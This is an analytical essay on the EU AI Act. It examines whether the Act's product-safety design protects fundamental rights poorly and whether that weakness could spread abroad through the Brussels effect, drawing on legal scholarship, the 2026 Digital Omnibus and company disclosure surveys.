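# The "Brussels side-effect": how the EU AI Act may export its weaknesses

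## The Brussels effect, the AI Act and the side-effect argument

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for others and has separate rules for the large models behind chatbots. Regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, but the EU opted for binding rules, as Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* points out. EU officials also hoped that those rules would spread beyond the EU. Their hope rested largely on the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread abroad because the EU market is too large for companies to give up.

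In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) argue that the Act will spread in this way, at least in part, and that the spread may do harm. Both were legal scholars at the European University Institute in Florence. They use "side-effect" to mean weaker protection of public values, caused by the Act's success as a model. Those values are democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights, which in EU law are the rights in the EU Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination and access to a court.

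### Bradford's theory

The term "Brussels effect" comes from Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU exports its standards without needing international institutions or other states' cooperation. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) gives a shorter, easy-to-follow account of the mechanism.

A foreign company has to meet EU rules for whatever it sells in Europe. If making two versions of a product costs more than making one, the company may apply the EU rule everywhere, even in countries with looser rules. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. The company has now paid to meet a stricter standard and competes at home with firms that have not, so it has a reason to lobby its own government to impose the standard on everybody. If governments respond by writing EU-like rules into their own law, Bradford calls that the de jure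 Brussels effect. Almada and Radu use the de jure form more loosely, to include governments that copy the EU for other reasons, such as pressure to catch up with a new technology.

None of this requires anyone outside Europe to like the rule. Bradford places the effect somewhere between cooperation and coercion, since companies would often prefer another rule and adjust because staying out of Europe would cost them more. Five conditions have to hold:

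- Market size. Losing the EU market must hurt more than adapting to EU rules. The EU's directive on recycling old cars had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but it did reach Japanese and Korean ones.
- Regulatory capacity. The regulator needs expertise and the power to punish firms or shut them out. The EU has plenty of both in competition policy and little in corporate taxation, where the member states have kept their powers.
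- Stringent rules. Only the strictest rule spreads, because a company that meets it also meets the laxer ones. In corporate governance the strictest rule after the Enron scandal was American, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.
- Inelastic targets. Whatever the rule governs must be unable to move out of reach. European consumers stay in Europe, whereas a European tax on financial transactions could send the trading to other financial centres.
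- Non-divisibility. The company must find it impossible, or too expensive, to do one thing in Europe and another elsewhere. Dow Chemical brought its entire production into line with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation.

The first four conditions give the EU power over foreign firms in Europe. Only the fifth extends a rule beyond Europe, and it is also the least stable of the five. The obstacle to treating markets separately is sometimes legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal collapsed worldwide because two companies cannot merge in one country and remain separate in another. But Bradford notes that when the obstacle is technical, companies have an incentive to engineer a way around it. Film distributors, for example, easily split the DVD market with region codes.

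Bradford contrasted this theory with an older fear about globalisation, the "race to the bottom", in which countries cut their standards to attract business. Earlier scholars had described a "California effect", in which firms adopt California's strict consumer and environmental rules for the whole American market. Bradford extended the idea to the world, with the EU in California's place, and the Brussels effect has come to stand for a race to the top. But Bradford writes that governments often leave their own laws unchanged, as the United States did in antitrust, privacy and food safety, while much of global business follows EU rules anyway.

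Bradford also leaves aside whether strict rules are desirable, and "top" in this theory means only that a rule requires more of companies. Almada and Radu's argument depends on the possibility that a rule requires a great deal of companies but does little for the people their products affect.

### How the AI Act works

Bradford argues that the EU's influence abroad is largely an unintended result of building a single market at home. The AI Act only partly fits this account. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, had worldwide influence in mind from the beginning, but the Act's legal form came from constraints inside the EU.

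The EU may legislate only where its member states have given it the power. They have given it no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, and the Charter does not create one. Most of the EU's powers cover a single field, such as environmental protection, but the Act was meant to cover AI in every field. The remaining option was Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the general power to align national laws for the sake of the internal market. The Act's first recital gives its purpose as "to improve the functioning of the internal market", in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2024). A few provisions, including those on remote biometric identification by the police, rest on a separate power over personal data, as the recital reproduced by EU Monitor explains. Almada and Radu write that the Act "shoehorns" the protection of rights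 into Article 114.

Article 114 requires a link to the market but no particular method, and the EU has many ways of aligning national laws. The Commission chose product-safety law, which lets a product onto the market only if it meets set requirements. This was a reasonable choice because the EU had decades of experience with such laws, other countries had often followed them, and the EU's network of authorities might help the Act avoid the enforcement problems of EU data protection law. Despite their criticism, Almada and Radu call the Act "a reasoned response" to the EU's goals and constraints. The Act's rules for risky systems follow the New Legislative Framework, the standard form of EU product-safety law. They place most duties on the provider, who develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, who uses it.

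The Act sorts AI systems by use into three classes and bans the first. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet.

The second class is high-risk systems, which the Act permits and which take up most of its text. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already fall under EU safety law, such as an AI component in robot-assisted surgery. Others appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Under Article 6(3), a provider can take a system on that list out of the high-risk class by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. No authority has to approve this assessment, but the provider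 must register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment.

All other systems fall into the third class, which the Commission estimates contains 85 to 95 per cent of AI systems on the EU market. The Act leaves these mostly to voluntary codes and other laws. However, Article 50 requires some disclosure for certain kinds of system, whatever their class, so the Commission counts four levels of risk in its overview instead of three.

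The provider of a high-risk system must build it to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which cover matters such as risk management, bias in data and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider must assess whether it meets them, usually on its own. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. Once the system is on sale, the provider must monitor it and correct any risks that come to light, and the authorities can impose fines or take the system off the market.

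The requirements describe outcomes in abstract terms, and harmonised standards are meant to give providers the more concrete specifications they need. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to have met the law. The standards are voluntary, but Almada and Radu expect that providers may find it hard in practice to cover all the legal requirements without standards or certification.

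General-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks, did not fit this scheme. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 based the duties for a system on its intended purpose, and a large language model has no particular purpose. A public body that builds a tool for answering citizens' questions on top of ChatGPT also becomes the provider of that tool, yet it may be unable to change the underlying model. The legislators therefore added a separate set of rules, now Chapter V. All providers of general-purpose models must disclose technical information (Article 53). Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce that risk (Article 55). A model qualifies if it passes a threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training, or if the Commission so decides (Article 51). Codes of practice help providers of general-purpose models comply, but following a code does not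 create the legal presumption of compliance that following harmonised standards does.

All these rules reach well beyond Europe. Article 2 of the amended Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers who put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. The Act also applies to companies abroad when people in the EU use their systems' output. This legal reach differs from the Brussels effect, though the two are easy to confuse. An American company that follows the Act for its European customers is obeying a law that binds it. The de facto effect appears only when the company treats its customers in Ohio or Brazil the same way without being legally required to.

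Few of the high-risk duties bind anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before most were due to start. The timetable now looks like this:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
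| 2 August 2026 | General starting date for the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under EU safety law |

The legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the harmonised standards and the setting up of national authorities were behind schedule. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For now, companies are only preparing for the high-risk rules, so it is too early to observe whether they apply them worldwide. The prohibitions and the rules for general-purpose models have applied for longer.

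### The side-effect argument

Almada and Radu's article appeared online on 19 February 2024 in the *German Law Journal*, four months before the EU adopted the Act. They worked from the near-final compromise text, whose numbering later changed. Their Article 52 is now Article 50, for example, and their Title VIIIA on general-purpose models is Chapter V. In outline, the argument has four steps:

1. The EU has limited powers, so it had to protect rights by way of a market law, and it gave that law the form of product-safety law.
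2. Product-safety law protects some values poorly, above all those that resist measurement as a probability times a severity of harm.
3. The Act will spread all the same, at least for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.
4. The weakness will therefore spread with it.

The link in step 1 is weaker than it appears. The treaties pushed the EU towards a market law, but the Commission chose the product-safety model from a wider set of options. If the form was partly a choice, some of the Act's weakness comes from policy, and later legislators could repair part of it without new powers.

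On step 3, the paper is more cautious than its title suggests. It agrees with earlier studies that predict a limited Brussels effect. It argues that market forces are unlikely to spread the prohibitions worldwide, since a company can go on selling a banned system wherever it is legal, and that they will probably have little effect on the large class of systems that the Act hardly regulates. Any Brussels effect could therefore come mainly from the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models.

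Almada and Radu describe two routes for step 4. In the first, companies, users and the public may come to believe that a system that complies with the Act protects fundamental rights well enough, and developers may then neglect whatever the Act does not cover. In the second, governments short of technical expertise may copy the Act, including its gaps, although most of them could legislate on rights directly. Almada and Radu consider the first route more likely. They also give an example from diplomacy. During negotiations on the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights (the Framework Convention), the EU tried to bring the treaty closer to its own Act.

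The side-effect argument is a hypothesis based on the text of the Act and Bradford's conditions. The paper measures neither the spread nor the harm. Its introduction speaks of a "risk", but a later passage says that a Brussels effect "will produce a noticeable side effect". The difference matters because steps 2 and 3 are not enough to establish step 4. A country without any AI law does not lose protection by copying an imperfect one. Protection falls only if the Act displaces something better, whether a stronger law that a parliament would otherwise have passed or extra care that a company would otherwise have taken.

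Almada and Radu argue that the EU should care about the Act's effects abroad, even if it has no duty to write good laws for other countries. Their reasons are that the EU treaties oblige the Union to promote its values in its relations with the wider world, and that the Commission itself presented AI regulation as a way of doing so. By that measure, an Act that spread its form but not its values would have failed at one of its own aims.

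Almada has since lowered his estimate of how far the Act's influence will spread. In *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (2025), he expects the Act to have "a limited reach as a global standard". A smaller Brussels effect would leave less room for a side-effect.

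## Does product-safety law protect fundamental rights poorly?

Almada and Radu accept that the EU had reasons for using product-safety law. They object that that law's methods were developed for physical safety and miss much of what matters about rights.

### Risk, interpretation and standards

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. This works well for an electric heater, because the manufacturer can test many heaters, count the faults and estimate the injuries. Almada and Radu argue that it works badly for two kinds of harm to rights. The first kind has dimensions that no number represents well. For example, if judges relied on sentencing software that defendants could not question, they might damage the right to a fair trial even when the sentence was right. The second kind builds up from practices that each do little damage.

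Almada and Radu describe risk under the Act as probability multiplied by severity, but the Act requires only a "combination" of the two, so a provider could grade risks to rights as low, medium or high without calculating anything. Someone must still do the grading, and Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, ask how a software company is supposed to do it. Under Article 9, the provider reduces a system's risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Human rights courts instead ask whether a measure interferes with a right and, if so, whether the interference is necessary in a democratic society. Even a rare violation counts, so a low error rate does not settle whether a system respects rights.

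The requirements for high-risk systems are also abstract. Providers must interpret them and then turn that interpretation into software. Almada and Radu consider this feasible for clear-cut rules but much harder for legal principles. Large systems are slow to change, so a provider's mistaken interpretation can stay in use for a long time, even after the law has changed.

Vague laws are common. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also contains broad principles. Smuha and Yeung are concerned with who interprets them. Under the GDPR, public authorities publish guidance, usually after inviting comments on a draft. The Commission can issue guidelines on the AI Act too, but Smuha and Yeung expect providers to rely mainly on harmonised standards. Those who interpret the Act also have less to reason from. Sousa e Silva (2024) points out in *The Artificial Intelligence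 Act* that it sets out no explicit principles, although ideas such as fairness and accountability underlie its rules. Mantelero (2025) considers the lack of AI-specific principles a weakness of a mainly risk-based approach.

Private bodies write the harmonised standards. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act, so anyone who accuses it of a breach has to prove it. Smuha and Yeung doubt that these bodies are competent to decide questions about rights. The bodies' experts are mostly engineers and computer scientists, large companies dominate the committees, and few members know how human rights lawyers reason. Civil society groups may take part, but most lack the time, money and technical staff. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. Standards bodies have also sold their texts under copyright, though the EU's Court of Justice has ruled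 that the public must have free access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

Even with good standards, someone must check that providers meet them. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, and self-certification has a poor record. Smuha and Yeung cite a study by Larson and Jordan that compared toy recalls in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, with recalls in the United States, where an independent party must certify them. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. This evidence is only suggestive, because the number of recalls also depends on how actively authorities look for unsafe toys, and unsafe toys are very different from violations of rights.

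Outside assessors don't guarantee protection either. A German certification body approved breast implants made by the company PIP after auditing its quality management system, without having to inspect the implants. PIP had filled them with industrial silicone, and about 40,000 women in France received them. A laboratory could have tested the silicone, but no comparable test exists for whether a hiring tool respects human dignity.

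Almada has also studied the problem with Nicolas Petit, a law professor at the European University Institute. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of two traditions of EU law, product safety and fundamental rights, which differ in structure. They examine the clash through three themes from the study of law and technology:

- The pacing problem: technology changes faster than law.
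- The regulatory lens: the legal framework that regulators use affects what they notice about a technology. A draft that Almada and Petit dated October 2023 instead had "a mismatch between means and ends" as its second theme.
- Path dependence: institutions tend to go on working as they always have, so authorities used to faulty goods may treat a violation of rights as one more product defect.

In another early version of the article, Almada and Petit warned that combining product-safety law with fundamental-rights law might deliver too little of both safety and rights protection. The 2025 article argues that the combination can fail if it does not account for the differences between the two traditions, which is a milder claim than saying that product-safety law cannot protect rights. Accounting for those differences falls to those who implement the Act and to future legislators.

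### An example: one hiring tool, fifty employers

Harm can accumulate while the error rate stays the same. Suppose 50 employers use the same hiring tool, 10,000 suitable people apply to all 50, and the tool wrongly rejects 2% of them at each employer. That makes 10,000 wrongful rejections (10,000 × 50 × 0.02), or an average of one per person.

If the errors are independent, the chance that a given person avoids all of them is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. The other 64% suffer at least one wrongful rejection, but hardly anyone suffers more than four, and everyone can still find work elsewhere.

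Now suppose that the tool errs on the same people every time, perhaps because it misreads unusual career histories. Then 9,800 people never suffer an error, and the other 200 are wrongly rejected by all 50 employers they applied to. The error rate per decision is still 2%, and each rejection is no more severe than before, so an assessment of risk per decision would give the same result in both cases.

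Product-safety law can still deal with such harm if the provider defines it as rejection by all 50 employers. Its probability would then be 2% in the second case and practically zero in the first. But the Act's definition of risk does not specify whether to define harm this way. An individual employer cannot discover the pattern from its own applications. The provider might be able to, but it has a commercial reason to prefer the figure per decision. Almada and Radu's point about cumulative harm therefore holds in a weaker form, since the method can capture such harm only if the provider looks for it or a standard requires the provider to do so.

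### The case for the Commission's choice

Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author at the Commission, has explained why it takes the form of product-safety law. In *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector*, Mazzini and Bagni (2023) write that the Commission wanted to regulate AI only where the risks made this strictly necessary, and with as little burden as possible. The New Legislative Framework was well known and already covered products containing AI, such as medical devices. In a 2024 interview with Samila, in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, Mazzini added that common rules prevent barriers between member states, and that leaving technical details to standards instead of fixing them in the law lets engineers keep developing solutions.

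Mazzini also contrasted the EU's preference for early prevention with the American reliance on lawsuits after harm occurs. Prevention has an advantage for protecting rights, because victims can sue only if they know what happened. A rejected applicant may never learn that software played a part, or that it made the same mistake at 49 other companies. The Act's requirements on data, bias and record-keeping apply before anyone is harmed, whether or not anyone complains. The Commission also considered rights when deciding which uses to list as high-risk. It included credit scoring, for example, because a bad score can cut people off from housing or electricity and such tools can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

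The Commission's 2021 proposal gave no rights to the people on whom AI systems are used, as Smuha and Yeung note, but the European Parliament pressed for remedies and impact assessments. The final Act contains four provisions on rights that Almada and Radu do not discuss in their main text:

| Provision | What it provides | Who has the duty or right | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | A fundamental rights impact assessment before use | Public bodies and private providers of public services, for most Annex III uses; all deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Most private deployers, including most private employers, have no such duty |
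| Article 77 | Access to a system's documentation, and testing if the documents are insufficient | Public authorities that enforce rights law, such as equality bodies | Individuals and campaign groups cannot use it |
| Article 85 | A complaint to the market surveillance authority | Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act | No right to compensation |
| Article 86 | An explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role in a decision | People whom the decision affects legally or in a similarly significant way | Covers most Annex III systems but no others; EU or national law can make exceptions |

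Gauci (2025), in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, considers these provisions too weak to change the Act's character. Under the GDPR, an organisation whose plans pose a high risk to individuals must carry out a data protection impact assessment, and if the risk stays high despite its precautions, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. Article 27 of the AI Act does not require such consultation. Gauci adds that the rights authorities cannot halt a system on rights grounds alone, since they depend on the market surveillance authorities to organise testing.

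But the market surveillance authorities have more power to protect rights than this account suggests. Under Article 82, they can require corrective action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to fundamental rights. Gauci rightly calls this procedure classic product-safety logic, but it also means that a system can pass its technical checks and still have to change because of its effect on rights. No one can know how often authorities will use this power until the high-risk rules apply.

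Other laws fill some of the gaps. Mazzini and Bagni stress that the Commission designed the Act to fit with existing EU law, including the law on fundamental rights, personal data and liability. In the hiring example, Article 27 would not apply to most private employers, but the GDPR would require them to assess the tool's effects on people's rights and freedoms, and it also restricts decisions made by software alone. If the 200 excluded applicants were disproportionately disabled or from one ethnic group, EU equality law could give them a claim for indirect discrimination. An equality body could then use Article 77 to obtain the tool's documentation. The records that look bureaucratic in Gauci's account would become evidence in a rights case, and victims of discrimination often lack such evidence.

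However, equality law will probably not help the 200 applicants if they have nothing in common except unusual career histories. They can ask each employer for an explanation under Article 86, but 50 separate explanations may not reveal that the tool is making the same mistake at every employer.

### Standards, the Code of Practice and the Omnibus in 2026

How well the Act protects rights depends heavily on what the harmonised standards require. Those standards were still delayed as of June 2026, according to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They can hardly ignore rights, because the requirements they spell out concern risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. But they may reduce rights to a procedure. A standard can require a provider to list the rights at stake and record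 its conclusions without specifying which interferences are unacceptable. A provider could then follow the standard fully and still sell the hiring tool from the example.

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models appeared in July 2025. Gauci sees its promise of less paperwork and more legal certainty as typical of administrative law. Its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Risks to fundamental rights are among the broader categories that signatories consider when looking for other systemic risks. Providers therefore have to fully assess discrimination only if they identify it as a systemic risk. This matters because hiring tools built on the same model may share its mistakes,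 so the pattern in the example could appear even if the 50 employers bought from different suppliers.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) probably harms rights most by postponing high-risk rules, including Article 27, so no deployer has to carry out an assessment under that article before December 2027. It also lets deployers reuse or refer to parts of a data protection impact assessment that already meet a duty under Article 27. This avoids duplicate work and does not change which deployers have the duty.

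Another change concerns the use of sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases. The new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models. They may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Council of the European Union document gives the example of tools for assessing permit applications, whose biases can keep whole groups from using public services. An employer could now check whether its hiring tool rejects disabled applicants more often. But Article 4a does not require this, and every such check involves more handling of data that has special protection under privacy law.

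Complaints under Article 85 can now also go to the Commission's AI Office. The Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and the EU text allows it to act on complaints about them.

The two new bans, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, protect dignity and private life more directly, but they also borrow from product safety. A provider breaks the law if its system foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards, even if the system was never meant to produce it. Legislators first decided which violations were unacceptable and then used design duties to prevent them, which suggests that the two traditions Almada and Petit describe can work together.

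The Omnibus exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act, but the Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes these as health and safety requirements, without mentioning rights. The omission may matter little for most machines.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo and the rights-minded critics who think the Act does too little could both be right, because a law that works largely through documentation can cost companies a great deal and still protect people poorly.

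### Copying the Act without the laws around it

If the GDPR and equality law provide so much of the protection for fundamental rights inside the EU, a country that copied only the AI Act would protect people less well than the EU does. Some provisions would barely function there. Article 77, for example, helps authorities that enforce rights law, so it has no effect where no such authority exists. The Omnibus has slightly increased the Act's dependence on other laws, since a European deployer can now use work it did under the GDPR to complete part of its rights assessment.

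Few countries that copy the Act would lack other relevant laws, though. Many have data protection laws, often modelled on the EU's, and many ban discrimination. If those laws bind private companies and are enforced, a copy of the Act could strengthen them by producing records that courts and regulators did not have before. Otherwise, the copy would still add some testing and documentation.

A company that applies the Act voluntarily outside the EU exports even less of it. It can sell the same tested and documented software everywhere, but it cannot reproduce Articles 77 and 85, which depend on public authorities. A customer in Ohio also has no legal right to an explanation under Article 86. The company therefore exports mostly the product-safety part that Almada and Radu criticise, without the remedies and other laws that make up for some of its faults in Europe.

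## Will companies apply the Act worldwide, and what would that do to rights?

Almada and Radu think a side-effect is more likely to come from companies than from governments. This would happen only if companies followed the Act in places where it does not bind them and people there ended up less protected as a result. Several researchers have forecast how widely companies will follow the Act, but there is hardly any evidence yet on how that would affect rights.

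### The five conditions applied to AI

Almada and Radu readily accept that the EU meets two of Bradford's conditions. Few global companies would give up a market of about 450 million consumers, plus the businesses and public bodies that buy AI. The EU also has the regulatory capacity, since it has hired AI experts and has enforced product-safety law for decades.

In February 2024, Almada and Radu judged the Act stricter than foreign law only on prohibited uses, on general-purpose models with systemic risk, and on the aspects of high-risk systems that product-safety law handles well. For most other systems, the Act requires little more than disclosure, and some countries have proposed tougher rules, for instance on the recommender systems that select what people see online. A company that met only the EU's rules for such a system could still break the law elsewhere.

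The inelasticity condition is also only partly met. A provider cannot escape the Act by moving abroad, but it may be able to use Article 6(3) to take its system out of the high-risk class, leaving it no high-risk compliance practices to export. Developers of general-purpose models have less room to avoid the stricter rules because they do not decide for themselves whether a model poses systemic risk.

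Non-divisibility causes the most disagreement. It does not hold for prohibited uses, which companies can drop in Europe alone, or for much of the software that public authorities buy, which suppliers already tailor to each customer. Almada and Radu expect it to hold where products share a general-purpose model. Most AI companies build on components or whole models from a few large suppliers. They cannot make a European version of something they do not control, and the supplier may find two versions too expensive to maintain.

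Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, reaches the opposite conclusion based on the structure of the market. AI applications lack the network effects that tie a social platform's users together, and a business can switch models without much disruption. Crum therefore expects a fragmented market in which providers easily adapt their applications to each country.

These two accounts mostly describe different parts of the same industry: a small number of models, and the many separate applications built on them. Whatever a developer does to a model to satisfy the EU will probably reach customers everywhere. The duties for hiring, credit and exam software apply to the finished application, which is easier to split into EU and non-EU versions. So the Act is most likely to spread through its rules for models, which deal least with rights.

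Products in different countries could even stop sharing the same underlying models. Mok (2025) points out in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that many governments want language models trained on their own languages and cultures. If those models succeed commercially, fewer products will be built on a model whose developer also had to comply with the Act.

### Which duties would spread

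*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) splits a company's choice into two decisions. The company first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell its EU-compliant version elsewhere or maintain a separate one. It will sell a single version if running two costs more than complying everywhere. Two versions are expensive when developers have to change something fundamental early on and then maintain both.

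The Commission estimated that the high-risk rules would add 6 to 10% to the cost of developing a system, and a study it commissioned put the figure at up to 17%. Companies pay much of this only once, which affects whether they follow the rules outside the EU too. A company that has built record-keeping into its software for European customers can switch it on in Brazil for almost nothing, but paying people to supervise the system there is a new cost every month.

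Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a 2022 report by Engler, applies similar reasoning to particular businesses. LinkedIn's algorithms for matching candidates with jobs learn from a single worldwide network of users, so changes made for Europe would affect nearly everyone. But if a developer builds separate hiring models for different employers, regions and languages, Engler expects it to follow the Act for its European models and apply only some of the requirements to the others. It might keep logs everywhere, because they are cheap and useful. It might also take less care in cleaning data and testing models where no authority can check, and it could decide that human oversight costs too much.

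Siegmann and Anderljung consider worldwide adoption particularly likely for the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their list omits the requirements on data quality and human oversight, which arguably help a rejected job applicant most, since biased data can cause a wrong rejection and a human overseer can reverse it. A company could therefore follow much of the Act abroad and still leave out some of its most useful protections. Almada and Radu describe a different problem, which comes from gaps in the Act itself.

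The forecasts agree more than their titles suggest:

| Kind of AI | Almada and Radu | Siegmann and Anderljung | Brookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | No spread through the market | Small chance, by changing norms | Mostly confined to the EU |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Likely | Likely | Likely, but foreign companies and governments will influence the standards |
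| High-risk services on international platforms | Likely | Likely for some worker-management systems | Likely |
| High-risk services built for one customer or region | Unlikely | Less likely, for example in credit scoring | Much weaker |
| General-purpose models | Likely | Possible | Not covered |
| Chatbots that must disclose that they are AI | Unlikely | Modest chance | Likely on websites, less so in phone apps |

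Both 2022 studies worked from drafts of the Act that differ from the final law, especially on general-purpose models. For those models, the Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) is more confident, predicting that large American companies will stay in the EU and generally comply with the Act even when operating in the United States. Bradford is also optimistic, writing in *Digital Empires* (2023), which Crum quotes, that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect".

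Almada and Radu argue that the Act's influence will spread and that this could do harm. Scholars who expect the Act to have wide influence support the first claim but not the second. Siegmann and Anderljung say that if the Act spreads, designing it well becomes globally important. If Engler's forecast is right, any side-effect would be concentrated in international platforms and regulated products, and an employer using locally built software would import neither the Act's benefits nor its gaps. Crum expects regulators to watch one another and copy selectively. Because the Act leaves so much to later standards and guidance, the EU could also correct a weakness that another country discovered first.

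Almada (2025) expects the Act to have limited reach outside the EU, but describes an indirect way its weaknesses could spread. A company may use the European technical standards as guidance when it builds systems for other countries, without deciding to comply with the Act. It would then carry over any gaps in those standards. Competing standards from international bodies and from NIST, the American standards agency, limit this effect.

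Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, notes that the firms Bradford expects to lobby for EU-like rules at home may lobby against them if they find the rules too burdensome or can sell a separate version of their products in the EU. Some American companies have already responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services or making Europe-only versions, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times. The article does not name the companies.

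### From compliance to neglect

If companies do apply the high-risk rules worldwide, Almada and Radu argue, the EU's reputation for strict regulation makes compliance look like proof that rights are safe, and developers work through the long list of checks in a technical standard without looking much beyond it. Harms that the standards miss are discovered only after someone has suffered them.

In the earlier hiring example, the vendor could tell an employer in Ohio that its tool complies with European law. The employer might then drop a plan to check whether the tool rejects the same people that it rejects at other companies.

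A Brussels effect that works through reputation carries more risk of false assurance than one that works through cost. Siegmann and Anderljung expect some customers to treat EU compliance as a sign that a product is trustworthy, which would give companies a reason to sell the compliant version abroad. The trust that persuades the employer in Ohio to buy the tool could also stop the employer from checking it. If the company sells one version everywhere simply because two would cost more, its customers may never hear about the EU rules and so have no reason to check the tool less carefully.

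It is less certain that developers will neglect what the list omits. Some will, especially if they aim only to comply. But the people a company hires to assess risks for the EU may also find problems that no standard mentions and persuade the company to fix them.

### What companies disclose

The best data so far come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies. A language model filled in a survey for each company from its public reports and policies, recording only what was clearly stated. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and the companies could correct their entries.

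About 13% of the companies said they align their AI strategy with a formal governance framework. (The report also gives 28.7%, but its sector figures fit 13% much better.) Of those companies, 53% cited the AI Act and 12% cited NIST's framework. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari's Euronews article on the foundation's later analysis of the same data, reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU.

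Multiplying these shares gives about 386 companies with a framework, 205 that cite the Act, and 96 that cite it and are based outside the EU. Those 96 are about 3% of the sample. Roughly 34 of them (35%) are American, and information technology is the largest sector among them.

Nearly half of the companies that cite the Act are based outside the EU, but so are at least 77% of all companies in the sample, so this is not strong evidence of worldwide influence. About 4% of the non-EU companies cite the Act, compared with at least 16% of the EU companies.

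Not even all of the 96 demonstrate a de facto Brussels effect. Hajdari states at the start of the article that the foreign companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains, correctly, that the Act binds foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU. Large technology companies are especially likely to have European customers. A company may therefore cite the Act because it must obey it in Europe, and treat its customers elsewhere differently. A citation also does not prove that a company complies with the Act anywhere, especially with high-risk rules that do not yet apply.

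The foundation and UNESCO are inconsistent about what their figures on rights are percentages of. They report that 7% of companies carry out human rights impact assessments. In two places this is a share of the whole sample, but in the summary of key statistics it is a share of the 28% that report any impact assessment.

The 7% almost certainly refers to the whole sample, which makes about 208 companies, or one in four of those that report any assessment. The figures for other kinds of assessment are 18% for data protection, 14% for privacy, 11% for environmental and 5% for ethical assessments. With the 7%, these add up to 55%. If they were instead shares of the companies that report any assessment, at least 45% of those companies would have carried out none of the five kinds.

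Hajdari adds that fewer than one in four companies assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights, "even among the most engaged with the Act". Hajdari does not specify which companies count as the most engaged. If they are all those that cite the Act, fewer than one in four means about 50 companies at most. Hajdari expected the law to require such checks from August 2026, but the Omnibus has since postponed the requirement to December 2027, and the requirement will not cover most private employers.

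Companies assess data protection more than twice as often as human rights. Data protection law in Europe and several other places already requires such assessments or similar ones, so the gap fits Almada and Radu's idea that companies do what the rules list and neglect the rest. It fits equally well with companies having neglected human rights all along. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the same companies did before they began to follow the Act.

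### Strict about what?

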